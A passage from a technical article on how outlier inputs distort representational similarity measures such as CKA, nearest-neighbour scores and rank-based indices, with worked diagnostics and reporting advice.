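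The random data had 20 outliers (2% of 1,000 points). If each has its own random direction, about ten of them have a positive dot product with any given input. Each neighbour list had ten places, so the outliers could fill nearly all of them, leaving about one on average for a true neighbour. The transformer data had 200 outliers, more than enough to fill every list.

Soares and colleagues confirmed this explanation by repeating the test with Euclidean distance. Both measures then stayed near 1 however far the points moved. We would expect this because ordinary inputs lose only the neighbours that moved away, and the only other lists that change are the outliers' own. For mutual neighbours, losing 2% of the entries and 2% of the lists gives a score of about 0.96.

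A single outlier can disrupt neighbourhoods throughout the data, as the paper warns, but it takes only one place on each point's list of nearest neighbours. With ten neighbours, it can lower the mutual-neighbour score by at most about 0.1, so the collapse in the experiment required many outliers.

Shared outliers can also raise the dot-product version of the mutual nearest neighbours score. Suppose two otherwise unrelated layers share 20 outliers among 1,000 inputs, and the outliers all point in the same direction within each layer. About a quarter of the ordinary inputs have a positive dot product with the outliers in both layers, so outliers fill both of their nearest-neighbour lists. The score would then be between about 0.12 and 0.25, depending on whether the same outliers have the largest norms in both layers. Chance alone would give $k/(n-1)$, or 0.01, according to the formula that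 Gröger and colleagues prove.

Huang et al. and Klabunde et al. both used shared neighbours to support conclusions from CKA. This is good evidence against an outlier effect only if they found the neighbours using Euclidean distance or normalised the vectors first.

### Comparing distances by rank

Soares and colleagues propose two measures that limit the effect of outliers with any distance function. The triplet similarity index (TSI) measures how often, across all sets of three inputs, two representations agree on whether the first input is closer to the second or to the third. The quadruplet similarity index (QSI) measures how often they agree on which of two separate pairs of inputs is closer together. Both are about 0.5 for unrelated representations if ties are rare, regardless of the number of inputs or neurons.

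An outlier can affect only the comparisons that include it. If $m$ of $n$ inputs stay unchanged, the fraction of triplets made up entirely of unchanged inputs is

$$c_{\mathrm{TSI}}=\frac{m(m-1)(m-2)}{n(n-1)(n-2)}.$$

If $S_U$ is the TSI score on the unchanged inputs alone, the score on all inputs lies between $c_{\mathrm{TSI}}S_U$ and $c_{\mathrm{TSI}}S_U+1-c_{\mathrm{TSI}}$. This holds no matter how far or in what direction the other inputs moved. QSI has the same bound, except that its constant has a fourth factor in the numerator and denominator.

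With 980 unchanged inputs out of 1,000, $c_{\mathrm{TSI}}$ is 0.94. The two versions in the experiment were identical apart from the moved points, so TSI could not fall below 0.94, and it settled close to that value. The bound also limits how much shared outliers can raise the score. If two layers score 0.5 on 980 ordinary inputs, the other 20 cannot raise TSI above 0.53, wherever they lie, whereas a single outlier can raise biased CKA from 0.09 to nearly 1.

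The guarantee weakens quickly as the share of outliers grows. Dominant images made up about 11% of the wide ResNet's batch, and at that share the bound allows an error of 0.29 in TSI and 0.37 in QSI, both more than half of the usable range between 0.5 and 1. The real error would probably be smaller, because the bound assumes the outliers flip every comparison they take part in.

TSI is practical to compute because we can sample triplets instead of checking them all. About 18,400 random triplets are enough to estimate it to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, regardless of the dataset's size.

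### A kernel that gives every input the same total

*Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* (Islam, Liu and Sarkar, 2025) keeps the general form of CKA but replaces the Gram matrix. Its measure, manifold-approximated kernel alignment (MKA), takes its kernel from UMAP, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. Each row of the new matrix is nonzero only for that input's $k$ nearest neighbours. The values decline the farther a neighbour is beyond the closest one, and a separate scale for each input makes every row add up to the same total.

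An outlier then has a row like any other, because its scale grows to match the distance to its nearest neighbours, even if they are very far away. With Euclidean distance, the outlier also rarely appears in the rows of ordinary inputs. Islam and colleagues say that fixing the row total makes the kernel less sensitive to lone outliers.

Their experiments test this only indirectly. One used the translated clouds of Davari and colleagues. As the clouds moved apart, MKA settled at a fairly high value, while CKA with a Gaussian kernel fell. This test moves a whole cloud of points, which keep their neighbours, rather than a few isolated inputs.

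In another experiment, CKA heatmaps for a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 showed the familiar block structure. The block was fainter with a version of CKA restricted to nearest neighbours, and fainter still with MKA, which showed none in the later layers. Outliers could explain this, but a measure of local neighbourhoods could also lose the block because neighbours change from layer to layer while the large-scale arrangement stays the same. Deleting the most extreme images and recomputing the CKA heatmap would separate the two explanations.

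MKA's clearest advantage over the simpler nearest-neighbour version of CKA was that it depended less on the choice of $k$. When Islam and colleagues merged five concentric rings of points one by one, MKA ranked the stages correctly for every $k$ they tried, but the simpler version did so only for small $k$.

### What robustness costs

Neighbour lists and rank comparisons are robust because they ignore how large a difference is, but some of those differences matter. Soares and colleagues give an example with four points on a line, at 0, 1, $D$ and $D+2$, where $D$ is very large. Moving the last point to $D+1$ halves the distance between the last two points. The order of distances from each point to the others doesn't change, so TSI stays at 1, while QSI drops to 1/3. In another example, they move a whole cluster far enough to change the layout of the data, and mutual nearest neighbours and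 CKNNA both stay at 1 because no point's closest neighbours change.

The same limitation affects conclusions about real models. After correcting for chance, Gröger and colleagues found that inputs have similar neighbours in image and language models, but that the local distances don't match. Comparing only neighbour lists would have missed this difference in distances.

Counting neighbours by Euclidean distance could have given sensible scores for most images in the ResNets without revealing that a few dominant images had enormous activations.

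*ReSi*, the benchmark mentioned earlier, lets us check whether magnitude carries useful information. It compares 24 measures on six tests with graph, language and image networks. One test uses groups of networks trained with correct labels or with labels randomised to different degrees. A measure does well if it rates networks from the same group as more similar than networks from different groups. The table gives the results for one network and dataset of each type, where 1 means perfect separation.

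| Measure | Graph network | Language model | Image network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.66 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Procrustes, overall scale removed | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| Procrustes, overall scale kept | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Jaccard similarity (shared neighbours) | 0.43 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Difference in overall magnitude only | 0.72 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

For the graph network, the difference in overall magnitude separated the groups better than shared neighbours did. For the language model, keeping the overall scale raised the Procrustes result from 0.49 to 0.86. But keeping the scale can also give misleading results. In a test of whether similarity tracked differences in the graph networks' outputs, the correlation was 0.63 with the scale removed and −0.18 with it kept.

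CKA, scaled Procrustes measures and neighbour counts with Euclidean distance are all unaffected by overall scale. CKA and scaled Procrustes measures still depend on the relative norms of different inputs, while neighbour counts are mostly unaffected by them. The benchmark therefore shows that magnitude can matter, but it does not measure how much information we would lose by ignoring relative norms.

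No measure was best overall. Across all six tests, CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image networks and eleventh for graph networks. Jaccard similarity, which compares lists of neighbours as mutual nearest neighbours does, was best for images, and neighbour-based measures also did well on graphs. Islam and colleagues ran the same tests on part of the benchmark and found a similar split. MKA had the best typical rank for images, CKA was clearly best for language, and the measures based on local neighbourhoods were nearly tied on graphs.

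None of the six tests adds extreme inputs, so these rankings don't measure robustness to outliers. CKA's first place for language is also weak evidence of how it handles massive activations, because *ReSi* used one row per text, either the token that feeds the classifier or an average over all tokens. An extreme token therefore could not become its own outlier row.

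## How to check whether a score depends on a few examples

You can run the checks below on two saved activation matrices without retraining either network. The first check takes the least computation. As before, $X$ and $Y$ are centered matrices with $n$ rows. The numerical examples use the earlier setting of 1,000 inputs and two unrelated layers of 100 neurons, where biased CKA is about 0.09.

### Plot the norms and projections

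One check is to compute the norm of every row in both layers, divide it by that layer's median norm, and plot the results. If the activations were normally distributed with equal variance in 100 directions, the largest of 10,000 norms would be about 1.3 times the median. With only 10 directions, it would be about twice the median. Rows with norms well above the expected maximum should be inspected.

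Next, find the direction $v$ of each layer's first principal component and plot the projections $z_i = x_i^\top v$. A second peak far from the first is the pattern that Nguyen and colleagues found in networks with a block structure. Three numbers summarise the plot:

```
norm  = sqrt(rowsum(X**2))
A     = X.T @ X
v     = leading eigenvector of A
z     = X @ v
share = sum(z**2) / sum(norm**2)        # variance share of component 1
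gamma = sum(norm**2)**2 / sum(A**2)     # participation ratio
n1    = sum(z**2)**2 / sum(z**4)        # examples behind component 1
```

The last number, `n1`, estimates how many examples the component depends on. It is about $n/3$ for normally distributed projections, and $n$ if the component splits the examples into two equal, compact groups. It is about 1 with a shared outlier at 20 times the typical norm, and about 10 with ten aligned outliers. If the component has a large share of the variance, a large `n1` therefore points to a real contrast among many examples, and a small `n1` points to outliers.

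Outliers lower the participation ratio, so the earlier threshold formula should use a ratio recomputed without the suspicious rows.

An extreme example does not necessarily change the score much. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) distinguishes, for statistical models in general, between outliers, which are unusual whatever we want to estimate, and influential examples, which change a particular estimate. The next check measures influence on CKA directly.

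### Leave out each example in turn

Removing example $i$ shifts the mean of the others, so we have to center the remaining rows again. One correction takes care of both steps. Because the columns of $X$ sum to zero, the remaining rows have mean $-x_i/(n-1)$, and likewise for $Y$. The matrix of products between neurons therefore changes as follows:

$$X^\top Y\;\to\;X^\top Y-\frac{n}{n-1}\,x_iy_i^\top.$$

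Let $C=X^\top Y$ and $a=n/(n-1)$. Expanding the squared norm gives the new numerator of CKA:

$$\|C-a\,x_iy_i^\top\|_F^2=\|C\|_F^2-2a\,x_i^\top C\,y_i+a^2\|x_i\|^2\|y_i\|^2.$$

The two terms in the denominator have the same form, with $X^\top X$ or $Y^\top Y$ in place of $C$. A short function computes the exact leave-one-out score for every example at once:

```
a = n / (n - 1)

function parts(X, Y):
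    C     = X.T @ Y
    cross = rowsum((X @ C) * Y)
    own   = rowsum(X**2) * rowsum(Y**2)
    return sum(C**2) - 2*a*cross + a**2 * own

loo = parts(X, Y) / sqrt(parts(X, X) * parts(Y, Y))
```

This takes six matrix products, while recomputing CKA separately for each of 10,000 images would take about 30,000. If the layers have more neurons than there are examples, it takes less computation to get $x_i^\top C\,y_i$ from the Gram matrices, as $\sum_j K_{ij}L_{ij}$.

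The function uses the biased estimator. For the unbiased one, you can delete the rows and columns of the most suspicious examples from both Gram matrices and recompute the score.

With one shared outlier at 20 times the typical norm, CKA is 0.90. Leaving out only the outlier lowers the score to 0.09, while leaving out any other single example changes the original score by about 0.0001.

### When outliers hide one another

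Leave-one-out scores can miss a group of outliers that together raise the score. If two shared outliers are aligned within each layer and both have 20 times the typical norm, CKA is about 0.96. Removing either one only lowers the score to 0.90 because the other remains, while removing both lowers it to 0.09.

| Aligned shared outliers | CKA with all of them | One removed | All removed |
|---|---|---|---|
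| 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.994 | 0.994 | 0.09 |

*Outliagnostics* (2019) says that one outlier masks another if the second stands out only after we delete the first. The opposite effect is swamping, in which an ordinary example looks unusual only because an outlier is present. Both can happen in CKA. When the two representations share one outlier with 20 times the typical norm, an ordinary example's product with that outlier typically contributes about ten times as much to the numerator as its products with all the other ordinary examples combined. The example's leave-one-out score therefore depends mostly on where it lies relative to the outlier.

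Adding up the effects of removing each example alone can greatly underestimate the effect of removing them together. In work on gene expression, *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023) estimates the effect of dropping a group by summing the influences of its members, an approximation that works best for small groups. But even for two examples out of 1,000, the leave-one-out effects on CKA can add up to a drop of 0.12 when removing both lowers the score by 0.87.

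We also can't try removing every possible group of examples. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020) defines the Most Influential Set as the small share of the data whose removal changes a result most. Even in a simple case, finding this set by brute force would mean repeating the analysis over a billion times, which would take more than 33 years at one second per run. There are about $2.6\times10^{23}$ ways to choose ten examples out of 1,000.

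A common alternative is to remove the most influential example, recompute all the influences and repeat. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) uses such stepwise searches because of masking. Stopping early can miss a large change in CKA. In the example with ten outliers, the first eight removals lower the score by only 0.03 in total, and the last two lower it by 0.87.

The terms from the leave-one-out calculation offer a cheaper way to spot groups. Each example's share of the numerator is

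$$s_i=\frac{x_i^\top C\,y_i}{\|C\|_F^2},$$

and the shares of all the examples add up to 1. With two aligned outliers, each has a share of about 50%. With ten, each has about 10%, compared with an average of 0.1% for all 1,000 examples. Sorting the shares and adding up the largest would reveal the group, even though no single deletion changes the score much.

The same calculation should be run on $X^\top X$ and $Y^\top Y$. An unshared outlier can have a small share of the numerator but nearly all of one layer's term in the denominator. (Individual shares of the numerator can be negative, so a running total may briefly exceed 1.)

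Another option is to use random subsets of the examples. For regression, *Multiple Influential Point Detection in High-Dimensional Spaces* (2016) tests each data point against many random subsets of the others, in the hope that at least one subset contains no influential points. Large subsets work poorly when there are many outliers. If 10 of 1,000 examples are outliers, a random subset of 500 avoids all of them about 0.1% of the time, while a random subset of 50 does so about 60% of the time.

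Small subsets require the unbiased estimator, because two unrelated layers of 100 neurons have a biased CKA of about 0.66 on 50 examples. About 90% of 50-example subsets contain at most one of the ten outliers, so their debiased scores would usually be low even though the score on the full data would be 0.99.

### Remove the largest examples in stages

The most direct test is to rank the examples, remove the top 0.1%, 1% and 10%, and recompute the score each time. One ranking is by norm relative to the median, using the larger of the two layers' values. Another, used to repeat the test, is by the size of the projection on the first component.

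We don't need to start again from the full matrices for each group. If $S$ is a set of $k$ examples, and $s_X$ and $s_Y$ are the sums of their rows in the two layers, removing the set and centering again gives

$$C_{-S}=C-X_S^\top Y_S-\frac{s_Xs_Y^\top}{n-k}.$$

This is the leave-one-out correction when $k=1$. The matrices in the denominator change in the same way.

Removing the same number of examples at random, and repeating this perhaps 100 times, provides a comparison. The table shows the result for the case with two aligned shared outliers. The last column gives the typical score after random removal.

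| Examples removed | Largest norms | Random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 0.1% (1 example) | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 1% (10 examples) | 0.09 | 0.96 |
| 10% (100 examples) | 0.10 | 0.97 |

The random removals show how much of the change comes from having fewer examples. In simulations by Gahtan and colleagues, unrelated layers with 1,024 neurons had a biased CKA of 0.093 on 10,000 examples. Removing 1,000 of those examples would raise the score to 0.102, according to the approximation for random data.

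However, random removal is too lenient as a control for the 10% stage. As noted earlier, removing the largest 10% of projections shrinks any component, even if no example is an outlier. A fairer comparison uses artificial data with the same covariances but no outliers:

```
W = [X, Y]                              # join the columns
G = n-by-n matrix of independent standard normal draws
Z = G @ W / sqrt(n)                     # then split Z back into two layers
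```

Every row of `Z` is a random mixture of all the real rows. Linear CKA depends only on covariances within and between the layers, so the artificial layers have about the same score as the real ones, with some extra sampling noise. But the artificial layers' variance is spread over all the examples. If the real layers share one outlier at 20 times the typical norm, removing the top 1% of examples would lower the real score from 0.90 to 0.09 and the artificial score by only about 0.01.

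One ranking may miss some groups of outliers, because a large group can determine the first component and leave a second group with small projections onto it. Repeating the plots from the first check after each removal can reveal the second group. Nguyen and colleagues did something similar when they showed the images with the largest projections after each round of removal.

Ranking the examples at one layer is enough for a heatmap only if the same examples are extreme throughout the block, as in the ResNets. Otherwise, each pair of layers needs its own ranking.

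Some studies search many pairs of layers and report only the highest score. Checking such a score means repeating the search after each removal, because a different pair may then have the highest score. Gröger and colleagues similarly point out that, in random baselines, taking the maximum over more pairs raises the expected score even when the models are unrelated.

### Change the estimator and the kernel

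One check is to compare the biased and unbiased scores. If the biased score is much higher, the cause may be a single shared outlier or too few examples for the number of neurons. For two unrelated layers of width $p$ and $n$ examples, having too few examples would by itself give a biased score of roughly $p/(p+n+1)$. With 100 neurons and 1,000 examples, that is about 0.09, which is far too low to explain a biased score of 0.90.

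A score can depend on a group of outliers even when the biased and unbiased estimators agree closely. Gahtan and colleagues found that their summary of similarity across layers changed by at most 0.002 when they switched to the unbiased estimator, but the change would also be that small if the data contained a group of 100 aligned outliers.

The next check is to compare the linear kernel, which Murphy and colleagues describe as almost universal in CKA studies, with a cosine kernel. The cosine version involves centering each layer's activations, scaling every row to length 1, centering again and computing CKA. Centering before scaling matters because a large mean vector would otherwise make nearly all the rows point the same way.

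With ten aligned shared outliers among 1,000 examples, the linear score is 0.994 and the cosine score is about 0.11. With 100 of these outliers, the cosine score would be above 0.99. That many outliers shift the mean so far towards them that, after centering, most ordinary rows point the opposite way, and scaling the rows doesn't remove this split in either layer. A large gap between the two scores is therefore a warning sign of outliers, but a small gap is only weak evidence that there are none.

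The cosine kernel also discards differences in norm among ordinary examples, and these differences may carry information. If the two kernels give different scores, the staged removals can show whether a few examples are responsible. Other similarity measures can also be unreliable references. In the test where Soares and colleagues moved 2% of the points, the scores for two variants of CCA fell less than the CKA score did, but still noticeably.

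### Resample the examples

An interval for CKA describes how much the score would vary with another sample from the same source. The leave-one-out scores already give a rough standard error, known as the jackknife:

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n}\sum_i\left(\mathrm{CKA}_{-i}-\overline{\mathrm{CKA}}\right)^2},$$

where $\mathrm{CKA}_{-i}$ is the score without example $i$ and $\overline{\mathrm{CKA}}$ is the average of these scores. With one shared outlier at 20 times the typical norm, the standard error is about 0.8, an obvious warning for a score that runs from 0 to 1. With two aligned outliers it is 0.09, and with ten it is only 0.002, although those ten examples still determine the score.

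The bootstrap draws $n$ examples with replacement, recomputes the score and repeats this many times. Any given example is missing from about 37% of the resamples and appears more than once in 26%. With one shared outlier, the biased scores would form two clusters, one near 0.17 when the outlier is missing and another at 0.90 or above when it is present. The two clusters would be visible in a histogram but not from an interval alone.

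The lower cluster is at 0.17 rather than 0.09 because the bootstrap repeats some examples, and the copies match each other in both layers. Repeats also distort the unbiased estimator. If the bootstrap draws a lone outlier twice, the two copies act like an aligned pair, and the estimate jumps from near 0 to about 0.92.

Drawing half of the examples without replacement is safer. The spread of the half-sample scores is roughly the standard error of the full score if no small group of examples dominates the score.

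A linear CKA score can be stable across bootstrap subsets and still depend on a small fraction of the examples. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), linear CKA was stable across 500 bootstrap subsets of 10,000 ImageNet images each, while CKA with a narrow-bandwidth Gaussian kernel needed 30,000 images per subset. Stable scores are useful for comparing models on the same kind of data. But if 1% of the images dominated the score, each subset of 10,000 would contain about 100 of them, and the score could be just as stable.

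A score can have a narrow bootstrap interval and still be sensitive to extreme norms. Gahtan and colleagues summarised the similarity between layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's language model, in one number based on CKA. Bootstrapping 10,000 text passages gave an interval from 0.0459 to 0.0462. When they scaled every token vector to length 1 before averaging, the number fell to about 0.036, a change about 35 times the width of the interval. In one layer, the first token's norm was about 310 times the typical norm. Since every passage has a first token, this does not show that a few passages were responsible.

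### Why heavy tails make intervals unreliable

Gahtan and colleagues prove that CKA converges to its true value as the number of examples grows, assuming that the fourth power of the activation norm has a finite average. The fourth power matters for confidence intervals because a covariance averages products of two activations, and the variance of that average depends on the squares of those products. If the average fourth power is infinite, the few examples with the largest activations can cause most of the sampling error, however many examples we collect.

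Xiong and colleagues prove a bound on the sampling error of centered kernel distance, the unnormalised counterpart of CKA. When they sample $M$ inputs, and $N_X$ and $N_Y$ neurons from the two systems, the variance is at most

$$\text{constant}\times\left(\mathrm{CKD}^2\,\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2\right),\qquad \varepsilon=\frac{1}{M}+\frac{1}{N_X}+\frac{1}{N_Y}.$$

For two layers that clearly differ, the standard error shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Xiong and colleagues also assume finite fourth moments, and point out that this always holds on a computer because very large values overflow. The theorem then applies, but the constant in its bound still depends on the largest fourth moment over all inputs. An input with activations 20 times the usual size can raise that moment by a factor of 160,000, and when the moment is large, the constant grows with the square of the moment,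 so the bound remains true but becomes too loose to be useful.

Resampling cannot reveal outliers that are absent from the data. If one input in 10,000 is extreme, a sample of 1,000 will contain no extreme inputs about 90% of the time. The bootstrap interval from such a sample might be narrow, even though another sample that included an extreme input could give a very different score.

Xiong and colleagues recommend resampling both inputs and neurons for their distance. This makes sense for brain recordings, which include only some of the neurons. When we compare two particular trained networks, we normally have every neuron and need to resample only the inputs. Xiong and colleagues also warn that the bootstrap is unreliable when the true distance is close to zero.

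### What the patterns mean

If the score falls sharply after a small removal but not after random ones, it depended on shared outliers. The remaining score describes the other examples, but it needs a baseline of its own. Shuffle the rows of one layer $K$ times and count how many shuffled scores are at least as high as the real one. The formula that Gröger and colleagues use is

$$p=\frac{1+\text{count}}{K+1}.$$

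With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible value is 0.001. Shuffling is more informative after removal, when shared outliers no longer distort the comparison.

If the score rises, unshared outliers were probably making the layers look less similar. Suppose two layers are identical except for one input, which has 20 times the typical norm in one layer. Removing that input would raise CKA from 0.26 to 1. If the score rises only at the 10% stage, it is worth checking whether those examples belong to a distinct group, such as one class, that the two networks represent differently.

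If the score stays the same, it may reflect most of the data, but outliers can also cancel each other out. Suppose two layers have a CKA of 0.5 on ordinary inputs. Adding a shared outlier at 20 times the typical norm and an unshared one at 25 times would leave the score near 0.5, so removing both would barely change it. Leave-one-out scores would reveal both outliers, because the score would fall to about 0.09 without the shared one and rise to about 0.92 without the unshared one.

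A steady score can also depend on a few neurons with extreme variance, so it is worth repeating the calculation without them.

A gradual decline in the score is the hardest pattern to interpret. If the score for the artificial data declines at a similar rate, there is little evidence of outliers. If the real score falls much faster, a fairly large group of examples may be responsible, and plotting them is likely to be more useful than trying another cutoff.

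### When the extreme examples are genuine

Deleting examples can discard real signal. The dominant images in the ResNets, for example, were ordinary members of the test set that the networks responded to strongly. Without those images, the score no longer measures how similar two layers are on the whole test set, weighted by the size of their responses.

This is a good reason to keep the original score, but readers should still be able to see how much it depends on a small group of examples. Reporting the scores with and without those examples, and showing the examples, lets readers decide which score is relevant to the claim. The original score may be enough to support a claim that two layers respond strongly to the same blue images, but supporting a claim that they represent most images alike also requires the score without the dominant images.

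Corrupted files and padding rows are usually not part of the data being studied, so they should be removed from the main analysis, with a note of how many there were.

The choice of examples to remove can also bias the result. Deleting whichever examples lower the score most can make almost any similarity look weak. It is better to choose the ranking and cutoffs before seeing the scores, and to report all the stages. A stepwise search is still useful for finding masked groups, but it gives a worst case rather than a corrected score.

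*An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* suggests stating the worst case as the smallest share of the data whose removal changes the result by a chosen amount. For example, a study could report that CKA falls below 0.5 after removing 0.2% of the images. A stepwise search may miss a smaller set with the same effect, so the 0.2% would be an upper limit on the smallest share.

### What to report

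- What one row of the activation matrix represents, the number of rows and neurons, any pooling or scaling, and the kernel and estimator.
- The largest norm relative to the median, the first component's share of the variance and the participation ratio, for both layers.
- The lowest and highest leave-one-out scores, and the total share of the numerator that comes from the top 1% of examples.
- The original score and the scores after removing 0.1%, 1% and 10% of the examples, together with the range from random removals of the same size.
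- The debiased and cosine scores, and an interval with the resampling method used.
- The most extreme images or texts themselves, or a description if they are private.
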